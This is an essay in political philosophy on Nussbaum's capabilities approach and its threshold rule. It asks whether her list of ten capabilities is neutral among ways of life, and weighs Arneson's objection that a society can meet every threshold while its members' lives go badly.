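# Perfectionism and neutrality in the capabilities approach: can justice be satisfied while lives go badly?

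## Capabilities, thresholds, perfectionism and neutrality

The capabilities approach is a way of judging societies by what their members are actually able to do and be. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen began it in the late 1970s as an alternative to judging societies by income or satisfaction, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a partial theory of justice on it. In her version, a just society brings every member up to a threshold in each of ten central capabilities, such as bodily health and practical reason, and leaves people to decide how to live.

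Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough. In *Description of Research*, an account of his own career, Richard Arneson writes that he has always resisted theories on which a society could be just "independently of whether or not its members are leading genuinely good lives". A country might ensure that everyone is healthy enough, educated enough, and free to speak, worship and associate, while many of its people spend decades on pursuits that do them little good, even though some modest change of policy would have led them to better ones. Arneson thinks such a country falls short of justice, and he has pressed the point against Nussbaum. To judge the dispute, we need to define a few terms, but first we need to ask what a theory of justice should measure.

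### What to measure

Anyone who wants a society to treat its members as equals has to say in what respect, because people differ. People with equal incomes still differ in health, and making their health equal would require spending more on some than on others. In *Equality of What?*, a lecture at Stanford University, Sen (1979) examined the main answers then on offer and concluded that all of them relied on too little information.

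Income is the most familiar measure. Sen (1988), in *The Concept of Development*, compared countries' national income per head in 1984 with their life expectancy. South Africa had an income of 2,340 dollars per head and a life expectancy of 54 years, while China had 310 dollars and 69 years. Sen grants that part of that gap reflects how unequally South Africa's income was distributed, but even if income were divided fairly, it would not be a reliable measure of how well people live. If two people eat the same food every day but their bodies burn it at different rates, one may be well nourished and the other not. Writers on the approach call whatever affects what people can do with a resource a "conversion factor". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) sorts these factors into personal, social and environmental ones. For example, how much a bicycle helps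 a woman get about depends on whether she can ride, whether custom lets women ride, and whether there are decent roads.

John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) set the terms for most later work, used a broader measure. He compared people by their share of "primary goods", things any rational person would presumably want: rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. Sen sees an advantage in this, since nobody can claim a larger share merely because only champagne and caviar will satisfy him. But on Rawls's measure, a disabled person with the same primary goods as everyone else has no further claim, however little he can do with them. Rawls replied that such hard cases can distract our moral judgment by arousing pity. Sen answers that the problem goes well beyond hard cases, because needs vary with health, climate, working conditions and even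 body size. He calls Rawls's exclusive attention to goods a kind of fetishism, because advantage lies in the relation between persons and goods.

Sen argues against satisfaction as the remedy, though it seems a natural one because it at least reflects what goods do for people. His argument uses a single case, which he alters as he goes. A disabled person gets half as much utility (pleasure, or the fulfilment of desire) from any given income as a neighbour whom Sen calls a "pleasure-wizard". If the neighbour gets u(y) from an income y, the disabled person gets ½u(y). A utilitarian wants to maximise total utility. With a fixed sum to divide, the total is greatest when the last unit of money adds the same utility for each person, that is, when ½u′(a) = u′(b), where a is the disabled person's income and b the neighbour's. Because each further unit of income adds less utility than the one before,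 a must be smaller than b. The disabled person, who was already worse off, therefore gets less money as well. Sen notes that this result holds only for people with low utility who also gain less from additional income.

Someone who wanted to equalise total utility would correct the result by giving the disabled person more. Sen therefore changes the example so that the man has a jolly disposition, expects little from life, or trusts that he will be rewarded after death. His utility now matches everyone else's, so equalising utility gives no reason to help him, although he is no more able to move about than before. Low expectations of this kind often come from hardship itself. An adaptive preference is one that a person has formed by adjusting to poor options. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum points to women who have lowered their wishes to fit their second-class status.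 She concludes that a theory of justice needs entitlements that are to some extent independent of people's preferences.

Sen suggests that all these measures miss a person's "basic capabilities", such as being able to move about, meet one's nutritional needs and take part in the life of the community. He meant equality of basic capabilities to be only a partial guide to one part of morality, and he expected the weighting of different capabilities to vary with the culture. His case is strong against using either goods or satisfaction as the sole measure, but it does not yet favour opportunities over outcomes, since one could describe the disabled man's deprivation just as well by saying that he does not get about as by saying that he cannot.

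### Functioning and capability

A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as taking part in politics or being well nourished. A capability is a person's real opportunity to achieve a functioning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives the usual example of a person who fasts and a person who starves. They may be equally undernourished, and so have the same functioning with respect to nutrition, but only the person who fasts could eat.

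A "real" opportunity requires more than legal permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a citizen who has every legal right to vote but lacks the capability, because her nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no means of getting there. Opportunities must also be available in combination. A poor single parent may be able to hold a job that feeds the family or stay at home to look after the children, but not both.

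Sen builds this into his formal definition. Given a list of the n functionings of interest, a possible life is an n-tuple that specifies how far the person achieves each one. A person's capability is the set of n-tuples from which she can choose. The fasting person's set includes lives in which she eats well, while the starving person's does not. Sen adds that choice can have value in itself, so two people with otherwise identical achievements need not be equally well off if only one of them had alternatives. But his and Nussbaum's main reason for preferring capabilities to functionings as a measure is that people should be left to choose among different ways of life.

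### The ten capabilities and the threshold

Sen has declined to say which capabilities matter most, out of respect for democratic deliberation. Nussbaum thinks that a theory of justice cannot stop there. Freedom in general is no target, she argues, because freedoms conflict: a firm's freedom to pollute limits its neighbours' freedom to enjoy a clean environment. Someone has to say which freedoms are central. She starts from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity and arrives at ten capabilities, on a list that she regards as open to revision:

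1. Life: being able to live a human life of normal length.
2. Bodily health, including adequate food and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, safety from assault, choice in sexual and reproductive matters.
4. Senses, imagination and thought, cultivated by an adequate education.
5. Emotions: being able to love, to grieve and to form attachments.
6. Practical reason: being able to form a conception of the good and to plan one's life.
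7. Affiliation: living with and toward others, and having the social bases of self-respect.
8. Other species: being able to live with concern for animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: being able to laugh and to enjoy recreation.
10. Control over one's environment, both political (participation, free speech) and material (property, work).

A society that fails to guarantee these to all its citizens, at some appropriate threshold level, falls short of full justice in her view, however rich it is. Nussbaum does not put the requirement in symbols, but it has a simple form. Let c(i,j) be the level of capability j that person i has, and let t(j) be the threshold for that capability. The society meets the requirement only if

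c(i,j) ≥ t(j) for every person i and every capability j.

Suppose that bodily health and practical reason each have a threshold of 5. If even one citizen has 9 for practical reason but 4 for health, the society has failed to meet the required thresholds. Neither her surplus in practical reason nor anyone else's surplus can make up for her shortfall in health. Nussbaum accepts that governments may have to set priorities for a time, but she says a society that neglects one capability to promote the rest has shortchanged its citizens. She likens the central capabilities to side-constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. So a government may not take away a citizen's freedom of religion to increase overall well-being.

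The thresholds are the same for everyone, but the resources that people need to reach them are not. A person in a wheelchair needs ramps and lifts to have the mobility that others get from a staircase. This applies Sen's point about conversion to a theory of justice. The rule also avoids a difficulty that Sen had admitted in his own proposal, which was how to weight different capabilities to form a single index. The rule needs no weights because it never adds capabilities together. It does need ten thresholds, and Nussbaum leaves much of the work of specifying the list to each society's citizens, legislatures and courts.

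The words "only if" make reaching the threshold a necessary condition for full justice. Nussbaum describes her list as a minimum and a partial account of justice, so a society that meets the threshold may still face demands of justice that the list does not cover.

### Two senses of perfectionism

Critics who find this standard too thin often call themselves perfectionists. In one of its several senses, perfectionism is an account of what makes a human life good. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) explains that such an account is objective because it identifies certain activities, states or relationships as good in themselves, and not because people desire or enjoy them. It therefore differs from hedonism, on which only pleasant experience is good in itself, and from the view that a good life consists in getting what one wants. Some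 writers follow Aristotle and derive the goods from the development of human nature, so they must say what human nature is. Others, including Arneson, use an objective list, on which things such as friendship, knowledge and achievement make a life better whether or not the person wants them. They must explain why these things belong on the list and others do not.

In politics, perfectionism is the view that the state may or should promote good ways of living because they are good, even where citizens disagree about them. It helps to reserve "perfectionism" for this political view and to use "objective account of the good" for views only about what makes a life good.

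Political perfectionists need not believe in a single best way to live. Friendship and understanding may both be goods that nobody can rank against each other, and Joseph Raz, the best-known recent perfectionist, holds that many incompatible forms of life deserve full respect. Perfectionist policies also need not involve force. A government acts on perfectionist grounds when it subsidises orchestras because music enriches people's lives, just as it does when it bans gambling because gambling degrades them.

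### Three senses of neutrality

Neutrality, the opposing view, holds that the state should not justify its actions by claiming that some ways of living are better than others. This is neutrality of justification, which Lehning (1990), in *Liberalism and Capabilities*, takes from Charles Larmore. Larmore wrote that the state should not promote any conception of the good life because of its presumed intrinsic superiority. Neutrality of aim means that officials should not try to advance one permissible way of life over another, whatever reasons they give. Neutrality of effect would require policies to leave every way of life with the same chances of success. Raz, who rejects neutrality, comes close to this when he says that a neutral state would have to give people an equal prospect of realising whatever conception of the good they choose. Lehning finds that too strong and asks only for a reasonable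 opportunity.

A policy can be neutral in its justification, aim or effect without being neutral in all three. If a government funds one church and ministers defend the grant by saying that the church's doctrine is true, they violate neutrality of justification. If they say instead that a strong national church keeps the peace, their justification is neutral, but they still aim to build up one religion. Another government might fund no church and open public schools for reasons that everyone accepts, with no wish to favour anybody. That policy is neutral in justification and aim but not in effect, because a sect that depends on keeping its children away from modern learning may lose most of them.

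None of these versions requires the state to be neutral about everything. According to Lehning, Rawls protects only permissible conceptions of the good, those that respect the principles of justice, which rules out a life devoted to dominating others. Many defenders of neutrality would also let the state promote goods that nobody reasonably disputes. Nussbaum now presents her theory as a form of political liberalism, the view that state power must be justified by principles all reasonable citizens can accept despite their different views of life. She primarily seeks neutrality of justification.

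A person can hold an objective account of the good and still want a neutral state. She may be certain that a life of friendship and learning is better than one spent at slot machines, but think that a government disrespects citizens when it acts on a judgment they reasonably reject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most influential recent critics of perfectionism argue this way, granting at least for the sake of argument that some lives are better than others but denying that the state may act on it. An objective account creates a presumption in favour of policies that promote the good, but considerations of respect, or evidence that the policies would be self-defeating, can overturn it. Arneson therefore needs more than a sound list of goods to make his case against Nussbaum, who can answer him without denying that such goods exist.

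### Where the quality of lives can drop out

The rule c(i,j) ≥ t(j) can leave out the quality of people's lives in two ways. First, it measures opportunities, so a society passes if everyone has a real chance of health, learning and friendship, whatever they make of those chances. Second, it requires only that every citizen reach the threshold t(j) for each capability, so a society whose members have barely enough passes, as does one whose members have far more.

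## How the capabilities approach is meant to stay neutral, and whether it does

Nussbaum's early theory took a side on how to live. In *Nature, Function, and Capability*, Nussbaum (1988) set out a view she found in Aristotle, on which politics aims to give each person the conditions for choosing and living a good human life. On this view, lawgivers must know what a good human life contains before they can decide how to distribute anything. Nussbaum keeps much of this content in her later theory but claims that the theory is neutral. Whether it can be neutral while keeping that content depends on how she defends her list of capabilities.

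### An Aristotelian beginning

On Rawls's account of primary goods, anyone would rather have more wealth than less. Aristotle disagrees because he sees wealth as a tool, and having too much of it can get in the way of the activities it is meant to serve. Nussbaum concludes that Rawls's theory of the good is too thin, since nobody can say how much wealth a person should have without saying what they would do with it and why that is worth doing.

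Nussbaum did not conclude that the state should make people live well. Aristotle defines citizens as those with the authority to share in judging and deliberating, and an Athenian chosen for office by lottery could decline. Aristotle also praised Crete for subsidising its common meals from public funds so that poor citizens could join in. In both cases the city opens an activity to people and lets them choose whether to take part. Nussbaum adds that if a city forced people to give to others, their giving would lose part of its value because they would not have chosen it.

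Still, Nussbaum ranks ways of living in her early theory. She treats a life devoted to pleasure, with no role for practical reason, as less than human. She also holds that the lawgiver should enable people to use their minds and senses well, and should do more than provide for this "in a minimal way". This raises a problem for a liberal, which Nussbaum listed among the hard questions her view had yet to answer. A state that runs schools on a rich account of the good may impose something on every child that rules out many later choices, even if the schools teach children to choose.

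### The turn to political liberalism

Hohlfeld (2025), in *Pluralism, Perfectionism and Political Neutrality*, dates the change to the late 1990s, and Nussbaum worked out the new version at length in *Women and Human Development* (2000). The content of her account changed less than its status. In the Aristotelian work, lawgivers learn what a good life consists in from an account of human functioning. In the later work, the list is a partial moral conception that citizens adopt for political purposes only. Nussbaum now hopes that people with different "comprehensive doctrines", Rawls's term for a person's whole religious, philosophical or moral outlook, will accept the same list, each for their own reasons. She also now sets the standard by asking what a life worthy of human dignity requires.

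The older way of arguing did not disappear, though. Latkovskis (2021), in *Capabilities, Autonomy, and Education*, finds four lines of justification in Nussbaum's later work. She tests each proposed capability against firm moral intuitions, and she argues that people with different outlooks could come to agree on the result. She also relies on an account of what is good for people that does not depend on what they want, and gives a supporting role to the desires they would have under better conditions. A political liberal can readily appeal to agreement, but it is harder to see how one can appeal to such an account of the good.

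### Five safeguards

Nussbaum relies on five features to keep her list of capabilities acceptable to people who disagree about how to live. One is abstraction, which lets each society work out the details. She cites Aristotle, who thought that every citizen must have some share in deliberating and judging, which in Athens meant the assembly and the jury and elsewhere took other forms. She also cites a 1945 Harvard committee that proposed setting very broad aims for general education, such as the ability to understand a scientific argument, and letting each school write its own curriculum.

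Stating the items abstractly removes many disagreements about local forms, but not disagreements about an item itself, and some items are quite specific. Brooks (2021), in *Are Capabilities Compatible with Political Liberalism?*, points out that bodily integrity on Nussbaum's list includes choice in matters of reproduction, which Roman Catholics would not accept as a right from the outset. Nussbaum also cannot let societies fill in the details however they like. A society whose traditions give women less food than men could specify "adequate nourishment" for women at the level they already get, and the item would then protect nobody who needed it. Nussbaum has to rule that reading out, and she can do so only by appealing to values that many people in that society reject.

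Another safeguard is that the state aims to secure capabilities and lets people choose their functionings. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns gives an example in LibreTexts' *Is the capability approach a liberal theory?*: everyone should have the opportunity to belong to a community and practise a religion, but a person may prefer to be a hermit or an atheist. Nussbaum adds that an unused opportunity hardly harms anybody. According to Latkovskis, the philosopher Rutger Claassen calls this defence the "standard move" in the capability literature because writers so often use it when critics accuse them of perfectionism.

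The move works well for a citizen who has no use for an item. It does not help with a citizen who objects to other people having it, as a Catholic may object to abortion, or with one who resents paying for it. It also doesn't explain why the list includes these opportunities and not others. Ian Carter, whose argument Latkovskis takes up, answers that a specific freedom gets its value from what it is a freedom to do. If the list protects the opportunity to play but not to collect bottle tops, that is presumably because play matters more. Nussbaum could reply that play belongs there because people with almost any plan of life want it. But this would differ from her usual argument, which is that the capabilities are part of a dignified life and not only a means to whatever people pursue.

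Nussbaum also avoids metaphysical foundations. Alasdair MacIntyre and Bernard Williams had accused Aristotle of resting ethics on a "metaphysical biology", which derives values from supposedly neutral facts about the human species. Nussbaum replied that whether an activity belongs to human nature is already a question of value. We ask whether the activity is so important that we would not regard a creature without it as properly human, and we answer by examining what people believe. Her later theory makes no claim about God or the soul. A Christian who thinks that God gave human beings their dignity and an atheist who traces it to their capacity for reason can therefore accept the same item on her list of capabilities.

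But people can disagree about values without disagreeing about metaphysics. The list includes being able to grieve, to long for things and to feel justified anger. Latkovskis notes that a self-proclaimed stoic may reject the free expression of such emotions, and the stoic's reason need not involve any view of what the soul is made of. In judging the life of pleasure, the early theory also ranked ways of living, and it needed no metaphysics to do so.

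The list protects liberty of conscience, political speech and association, so citizens who think it is wrong can say so, live differently and campaign to change it. These protections limit what a state can do to dissenters, but they do not make the state's reasons neutral. A country with an established church, for example, can allow free speech and worship while still favouring one religion.

### Overlapping consensus

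Nussbaum's remaining safeguard is agreement, and it matters most to her claim to be a political liberal. Rawls thought that free societies will always contain reasonable people with incompatible comprehensive doctrines. He therefore looked for an overlapping consensus on a political conception of justice, which each of them could accept from within their own outlook. As Brooks explains, citizens have to argue for it with "public reasons", which any of them could accept. "Our scripture forbids it" is not a public reason, since it persuades only those who accept the scripture's authority. Nussbaum claims that her list could in time win such a consensus around the world, though it does not have one now.

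Whether the capabilities approach could stay neutral depends on where people start. Katzer (2010), in *The Basis of Universal Liberal Principles in Nussbaum’s Political Philosophy*, examines whether each of three methods Nussbaum has used to select the capabilities leads to equal liberties, non-discrimination and democracy. In her earlier writings, Nussbaum consulted the myths and stories in which different peoples describe human life. But many of these defend inequality. The Roman historian Livy, for instance, retells the parable of Menenius Agrippa, which compares a society to a body whose members each have their proper place. So anyone who draws liberal principles from the world's literature must first choose which stories to count.

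Nussbaum also asked what a life must contain for us to recognise it as human at all. This standard is too low. People who live under a dictatorship are recognisably human, so the test cannot show that they are entitled to vote.

That leaves the overlapping consensus, which Rawls could draw from the shared institutions of a democratic society. Nussbaum wants a consensus that covers every society, and many have no such institutions. More than 160 states have ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, though Katzer observes that many of them support it only in words. Nussbaum therefore describes the agreement that people would reach if they were free from intimidation and asked what a life worthy of human dignity requires. In its modern use, the idea of dignity implies that all human beings have equal moral status. Katzer argues that people who reason from this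 idea will reach liberal principles because they assumed equality at the start.

This is less damaging to Nussbaum's neutrality than it may seem. Rawls too assumes that citizens are free and equal, and no liberal theory is neutral about that. If equality justifies those parts of the list, they rest on a claim about what people owe one another, which a political liberal may make, and not on a claim about which lives are best. But equality supports some items much better than others. It is a plain reason to let everyone vote and worship freely and to forbid discrimination, but no obvious reason to think that everyone needs recreation or a relationship with nature. If one person has these and another does not, equality may be a reason to object to the difference, but people are just as equal if nobody has them as if everybody does.

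### Sen's alternative

Sen avoids many of these difficulties by refusing to write a list. He thinks justice should concern the capabilities that people "have reason to value", and that people should work out what these are by reasoning together.

Having reason to value something is different from wanting it. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, describes two processes Sen has in mind. One works through institutions such as voting and a free press. In the other, which is more personal, people discuss their priorities with others whose lives differ from theirs and revise them in light of what they learn. Sen compares this with correcting an illusion. The sun and the moon look the same size from the earth, and someone who does not know how far away each is will believe that they are. Similarly, a woman who lives where the authorities bar girls from school may say that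 education has no value. Through discussion she can learn how others live and test that opinion, though Sen does not tell her what she must conclude.

Jansson argues that this procedure is not neutral either. Sen assumes, before anyone has deliberated, that public deliberation and the capabilities people need to take part in it are valuable. The purpose of the personal process is autonomy, which means directing one's life by values one has examined. Many people instead let tradition, a religious text or a grandmother's word decide what is worth doing, and Sen's procedure does not accept this. Sen might reply that his idea of autonomy is purely formal and allows any value the person endorses on reflection. But then a prisoner who had come to think his captors were right to torture him could count as autonomous. Because Sen wants to detect preferences shaped by deprivation, Jansson thinks Sen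 also needs to say something about the conditions in which people form their values, and that this commits him to a view of what is good for them.

The first part of this argument succeeds, because no procedure can justify itself by its own results, so somebody has to value it beforehand. But it does not follow that Sen is a perfectionist. He could value public discussion because it exposes mistakes and gives everyone a say, without holding that an examined life goes better than an obedient one. A woman who hears what others think and then decides to go on following her grandmother has done all that the procedure requires. Jansson's conclusion depends on the stronger claim that her life would have been worse if she had never questioned her grandmother, and Sen need not make that claim.

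Sen's procedure is less controversial than Nussbaum's list because it guarantees less. In her Aristotelian paper, Nussbaum warned that a society can teach people not to value things as well as not to want them, and that values may sometimes be easier to corrupt than desires. Argument often persuades people that a career or an education is not for them, but it will not persuade a hungry man that he is not hungry. If people have been brought up to believe that women should have less, discussion among them may confirm that belief.

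### Is the list a view of the good life?

Many philosophers doubt that Nussbaum has become a political liberal. Linda Barclay argued in 2003 that her theory is still a form of perfectionist liberalism. Nussbaum replied the same year and has continued to defend the label, mainly by appealing to respect for citizens who disagree about how to live. Hohlfeld cites later critics, including Claassen and Marcus Düwell, who wrote in 2013 that parts of Rawls's political liberalism cause problems for her, and Robeyns, who wrote in 2016 that some of her commitments undermine her claim to be "fully politically liberal". Arneson, by contrast, accepts that Nussbaum has combined the capabilities approach with political liberalism, and criticizes her for not being a perfectionist.

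The general capabilities approach does not settle the dispute over neutrality. According to LibreTexts, a capability theory could allow state paternalism on the grounds that people often choose irrationally. Another could put protecting the vulnerable ahead of people's power to shape their own lives. Both theories would still measure how people fare by their capabilities or functionings. So if Nussbaum's theory is neutral, its neutrality must come from what she adds to the general approach.

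Latkovskis tests her theory with two questions from the philosopher Jonathan Quong. Does it rest on some ideal of a worthwhile life? And does it allow the state to promote or discourage ways of life because of their intrinsic value?

Latkovskis argues that most of Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities rests on intuitions about the good that reasonable people can reject. Many would not think a life worse for lacking creative expression, for example. Nussbaum has answered that Rawls relies on intuitions too, and that her entitlements "flesh out" the idea of dignity rather than being deduced from it. Latkovskis replies that people who agree that dignity is valuable may flesh it out in incompatible ways, and so may still disagree about the ten items.

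The answer to the second question is more qualified. Latkovskis grants that Nussbaum differs from thoroughgoing perfectionists because she does not ask the state to maximise human excellence or to make anyone use their capabilities. But on her view, a society that denies someone the chance to make music deprives that person of something good, and does not merely frustrate a plan they happened to have. Latkovskis concludes that Nussbaum's list outlines a valuable human life and leaves people to fill in the rest.

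Part of this case relies on too strict a test. Latkovskis borrows Eric Nelson's idea that a capability is not neutral if providing it conflicts with even one citizen's view of the good. Almost nothing a state provides would pass this test. Even Rawls's primary goods would fail, because they include free choice of occupation, which conflicts with the view of a father who believes that sons must follow their fathers' trade.

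A fairer test is whether the state could justify each item on the list without ranking ways of life. It can do this for much of the list. People need health and some education for nearly any plan they might have, and they need protection from assault. Equal citizenship supports the political liberties. Play is harder to justify this way. A government could say that people need free time to pursue their own plans. But this reason supports only shorter working hours, and a devout citizen might spend the free time entirely in prayer. It does not support the claim that every human being should be able to laugh and enjoy recreation.

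### The dilemma

As this example suggests, Nussbaum can make a disputed item neutral by narrowing it, but the narrower item supports less. Latkovskis considers what would happen if she did this throughout the list. A strictly political list would keep basic welfare and legal protections, and would drop play, creative expression and concern for other species. It would cover only what people are able to do in relation to the state, rather than what they are able to do and be in general.

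The problem also affects the items that such a list would keep. Imagine two women with the same schooling, money and legal rights, neither of whom stands for office. One has thought about it and would rather do something else. The other was taught from childhood that women are unfit to govern, and has never seen standing for office as open to her. Latkovskis calls the first case a forgone capability and the second a failed one, and argues that a politically liberal theory cannot distinguish them. To treat the second woman's situation as an injustice, the state would have to hold that people should be able to examine the norms they grew up with, which some traditional communities reject. Nussbaum therefore needs a rich list to support all the demands she bases on it, and a rich list is controversial.

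The dilemma affects some parts of the theory more than others. A government that secured only health, schooling, physical safety and equal liberties for everyone would do more than many governments do now, and it could defend all of this without ranking lives. It could not defend in the same way the claim that a society wrongs its members if they have no chance to play or to live with nature. Hohlfeld is more favourable to Nussbaum, arguing that the weak perfectionist tendencies in her theory are consistent with political liberalism, but that Nussbaum has good reason to clarify some ambivalent statements.

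### Neutral reasons and unequal effects

Defenders of the list can also reply that a neutral justification does not require neutral effects. Suppose a government defends public schools by saying that citizens need to read in order to vote and find work. This justification can be neutral even if a sect loses its children to the schools and finds it harder to survive, because political liberals never promised that all ways of life would do equally well. This reply defeats much of Nelson's test. It also partly answers the worry about schools that Nussbaum raised in 1988, because closing off some later choices need not violate neutrality if citizens can share the reasons for doing so.

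Nussbaum still has to supply those reasons. Latkovskis explores whether she could rely more on informed desires, by arguing that everyone would want the listed capabilities if nobody had manipulated them and they knew how their desires had come about. The justification would then depend on what people would want, not on what is good regardless of their desires. But people disagree about what counts as manipulation. Someone who thinks it right for people to accept their parents' beliefs without question will not agree that doing so corrupts their desires. If Nussbaum uses only conditions that nobody disputes, they may be too weak to identify desires that a restrictive upbringing has distorted.

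The reply also does not help when the dispute is about the reason itself. Brooks gives the example of the Puritans, who did not accept leisure as a good. If the state tells a Puritan that it funds playgrounds because a life without play falls short of human dignity, he can accept that policies have unequal effects and still reject the justification for this one.

### Brooks's third way

Brooks agrees that reproductive choice and play keep Nussbaum's list from being the object of an overlapping consensus, but he thinks the list can fit into Rawls's theory at another point. Sen had proposed that Rawls turn his list of primary goods into a list of capabilities. Rawls declined because citizens need a standard they can easily apply and check, and capabilities are much harder to measure than rights or incomes. He also suspected that an account of capabilities would turn out to be a comprehensive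 doctrine.

Brooks thinks both objections apply to Sen's version but not to Nussbaum's. Nussbaum offers a definite list with thresholds, much as Rawls guarantees a social minimum of primary goods. To show that her list is too rich, Rawls would have to show that it is incompatible with some reasonable doctrine, not only that it contains more than his own. Brooks therefore combines the two proposals, proposing that Nussbaum's capabilities should serve as a fuller account of primary goods, the role Sen had in mind. Nussbaum has said that her list could play this role, but she thinks this would force Rawls to overhaul his theory, especially his account of economic justice.

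The move probably does not solve the problem. A list tells officials what to measure, but including practical reason on it does not make practical reason easier to measure. More importantly, Rawls's primary goods belong to the political conception of justice that citizens are supposed to endorse in an overlapping consensus. A Catholic who cannot accept a guarantee of reproductive choice as part of that consensus has the same reason to reject it as a primary good. Brooks's own examples seem to show the incompatibility that he says Rawls would have to find.

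He suggests getting round it by describing the disputed items more thinly. The constitution would protect bodily integrity, and citizens would use public reasons to decide about reproductive choice. Catholics could accept that arrangement. But if citizens decided against reproductive choice, a woman who needed it could no longer appeal to the list.

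## The objection that everyone could have enough capability and still live badly

Even if Nussbaum could defend every item on her list to every reasonable citizen, Arneson's main objection would remain. He thinks a society in which everyone has the listed capabilities could still be unjust if its members' lives went badly when they could have gone well.

Arneson took up this theme early, dropped part of it, and later returned to it. In his doctoral dissertation, he criticised Rawls for not placing an objective account of well-being (how well a life goes for the person who lives it) at the centre of his theory of justice. He published none of this, and by 1989 he was instead defending the view that justice requires equal opportunity for welfare. The economist Marc Fleurbaey then convinced him that a theory concerned only with opportunities is too hard on people who waste theirs. Arneson renounced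 equal opportunity for welfare in 1999 and published *Perfectionism and Politics* in the journal *Ethics* the next year. In the same volume, Nussbaum replied to him and three other critics in *Aristotle, Politics, and Human Capabilities* (2000).

### Arneson's argument

Arneson counts *Perfectionism and Politics* among the essays in which he began to work out the theory of justice he now holds. Read together with that theory, the objection has four premises and a conclusion:

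1. Some lives go better than others for the people who live them, whatever those people happen to want.
2. The members of a society owe one another help in leading good lives, with the benefits fairly distributed, and the state may enforce this duty.
3. Opportunities matter to justice only because of the good they do.
4. Everyone could reach the threshold for every central capability while many people led much worse lives than they could have led.
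5. Therefore, a society can bring everyone up to the threshold and still fall short of justice.

Premise 1 comes from Arneson's objective list of goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rawls had described perfectionism differently, as the demand that a society achieve as much excellence as possible in art, science and culture. A country could meet that demand by producing a few great composers, even if everyone else led dull lives. Arneson's premise is about how well each person's life goes, so it gives no special standing to great art.

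The objection would also work with a weaker premise than Premise 1. In his early essays, Arneson took welfare to be the satisfaction of the preferences that would survive full information and critical scrutiny. On that view too, people's lives go badly if they spend decades on a pastime they would have dropped had they known what else they could do. The objection would fail only if we measured people's lives by whether they get what they now want.

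The objection depends mainly on premise 2. Arneson calls justice "the properly enforceable component of morality", and he thinks that what it enforces is the promotion of good lives. His later essay *Equality's Demands Are Reasonable* contrasts two kinds of egalitarianism. His own, which descends from John Stuart Mill's utilitarianism, is concerned with how well people's lives go, while its rival, which descends from Rousseau and Kant, is concerned with whether people relate to one another as equals. An egalitarian of the rival kind can reject premise 2. If a country's citizens have the same rights and nobody dominates anybody else, she may say that they have given one another what equals owe, even if many of them are wasting their lives. Nussbaum can give this answer too, because she starts from the equal dignity of all human beings. Arneson finds the egalitarianism concerned with well-being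 more attractive, but the example of a society whose members live badly will not by itself convince someone who starts from the other kind.

To support premise 3, Arneson asks us to imagine that we could give a person a valuable opportunity but knew for certain that it would do no good to her or anyone else. If opportunities mattered in themselves, our duty to provide this one would be as strong as ever, but Arneson thinks we would have no such duty. He is surely right about a swimming pool that nobody will ever use. The vote is a harder case, because a man who has never voted and never will still seems to have a complaint if officials strike him off the register. Arneson need not accept this, since he denies that anyone has an intrinsic right to a say in government, but many people would.

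Arneson does not need premise 3 in this strong form. The objection works if justice depends partly on how people's lives turn out, even if their freedom to choose matters too. Someone who holds this weaker view can still object to a society in which people have the opportunities but get little good from them.

### Two societies

An invented example illustrates the possibility described in premise 4. Suppose each central capability is scored from 0 to 10, with every threshold at 5, and every citizen of societies A and B scores 6 on all ten capabilities. Suppose also that each life has a well-being score from 0 to 100, leaving aside how anyone could measure this. Every life scores 20 in A and 70 in B, because schooling, work and public culture in B lead people to use their options better. A could become B without anyone losing any capability.

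Both societies satisfy the threshold rule, because everyone has a level of 6 in every capability and each threshold is 5. If justice requires only that everyone reach the thresholds, both societies are just, and the rule gives no reason to prefer B.

The scores are uniform to rule out other complaints about A. Everyone in A has the same score, so the trouble with A is not inequality. Everyone would gain 50 points if A became B, so nobody would have to lose anything for others to gain. Since the central capabilities include free speech, free worship and the vote, the people of B are as free as the people of A.

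Nussbaum might say that we can't hold capability fixed in this way. In Ethos' *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), she describes a capability as a combination of "internal formation with external possibility", meaning that a person must have developed the ability to do something as well as having the outward chance to do it. Schools that teach people to use their options better would presumably develop some of these abilities, so the citizens of B may have a capability of 7 for practical reason, while the citizens of A have 6.

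Even so, both societies pass, because 6 and 7 are above the threshold of 5. Nussbaum could raise the threshold to 7, which would make A fail, but a critic could then describe two societies at 8 whose members' lives differed just as much.

Nussbaum might also object to putting a whole life on a single scale. According to Crooked Timber's review *Martha Nussbaum’s Creating Capabilities* (2011), she holds that different capabilities are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures them all. She could say the same of the goods in a life. But the example does not depend on adding those goods up. We can suppose that people in B have closer friendships, understand more and achieve more than people in A, and are worse off in no respect. Then B is better for them however much weight we give to each good.

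The example supports a weaker claim than Arneson's own theory. It shows that the threshold rule gives no weight to how well people live once they have enough capability, but not how much weight a better rule should give. Arneson rejects any doctrine that gives civil liberties strict priority over promoting well-being and distributing it fairly. He might therefore have to consider a society in which lives scored 75 but the state had cut political speech to a level of 4. Someone can prefer B to A and still refuse that trade, because the people of B give up none of their liberties.

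### How people with enough could live badly

People in A might live badly because they leave good options unused. A town might have a clinic, evening classes and a football club, all free and close by, that hardly anyone uses. Many capability theorists would notice this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that evaluations using Sen's approach must consider what people achieve as well as what they are free to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that some people who apply the approach assess functionings, or functionings and capabilities together. Anyone who compared functionings in A and B would see a large difference.

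Nussbaum, however, counts only capabilities. She uses the approach both to compare quality of life across countries and to build a theory of basic justice, and Crooked Timber reports that in both she looks at choice or freedom rather than achievements. She would therefore have no ground for ranking B above A, even when comparing only how well people live. An official applying her theory could still treat the empty clinic as evidence that people lack a real opportunity to use it, perhaps because they fear that their neighbours will see them there. But if the official looked into it and found that nothing was stopping them, there would be nothing further to correct under her theory.

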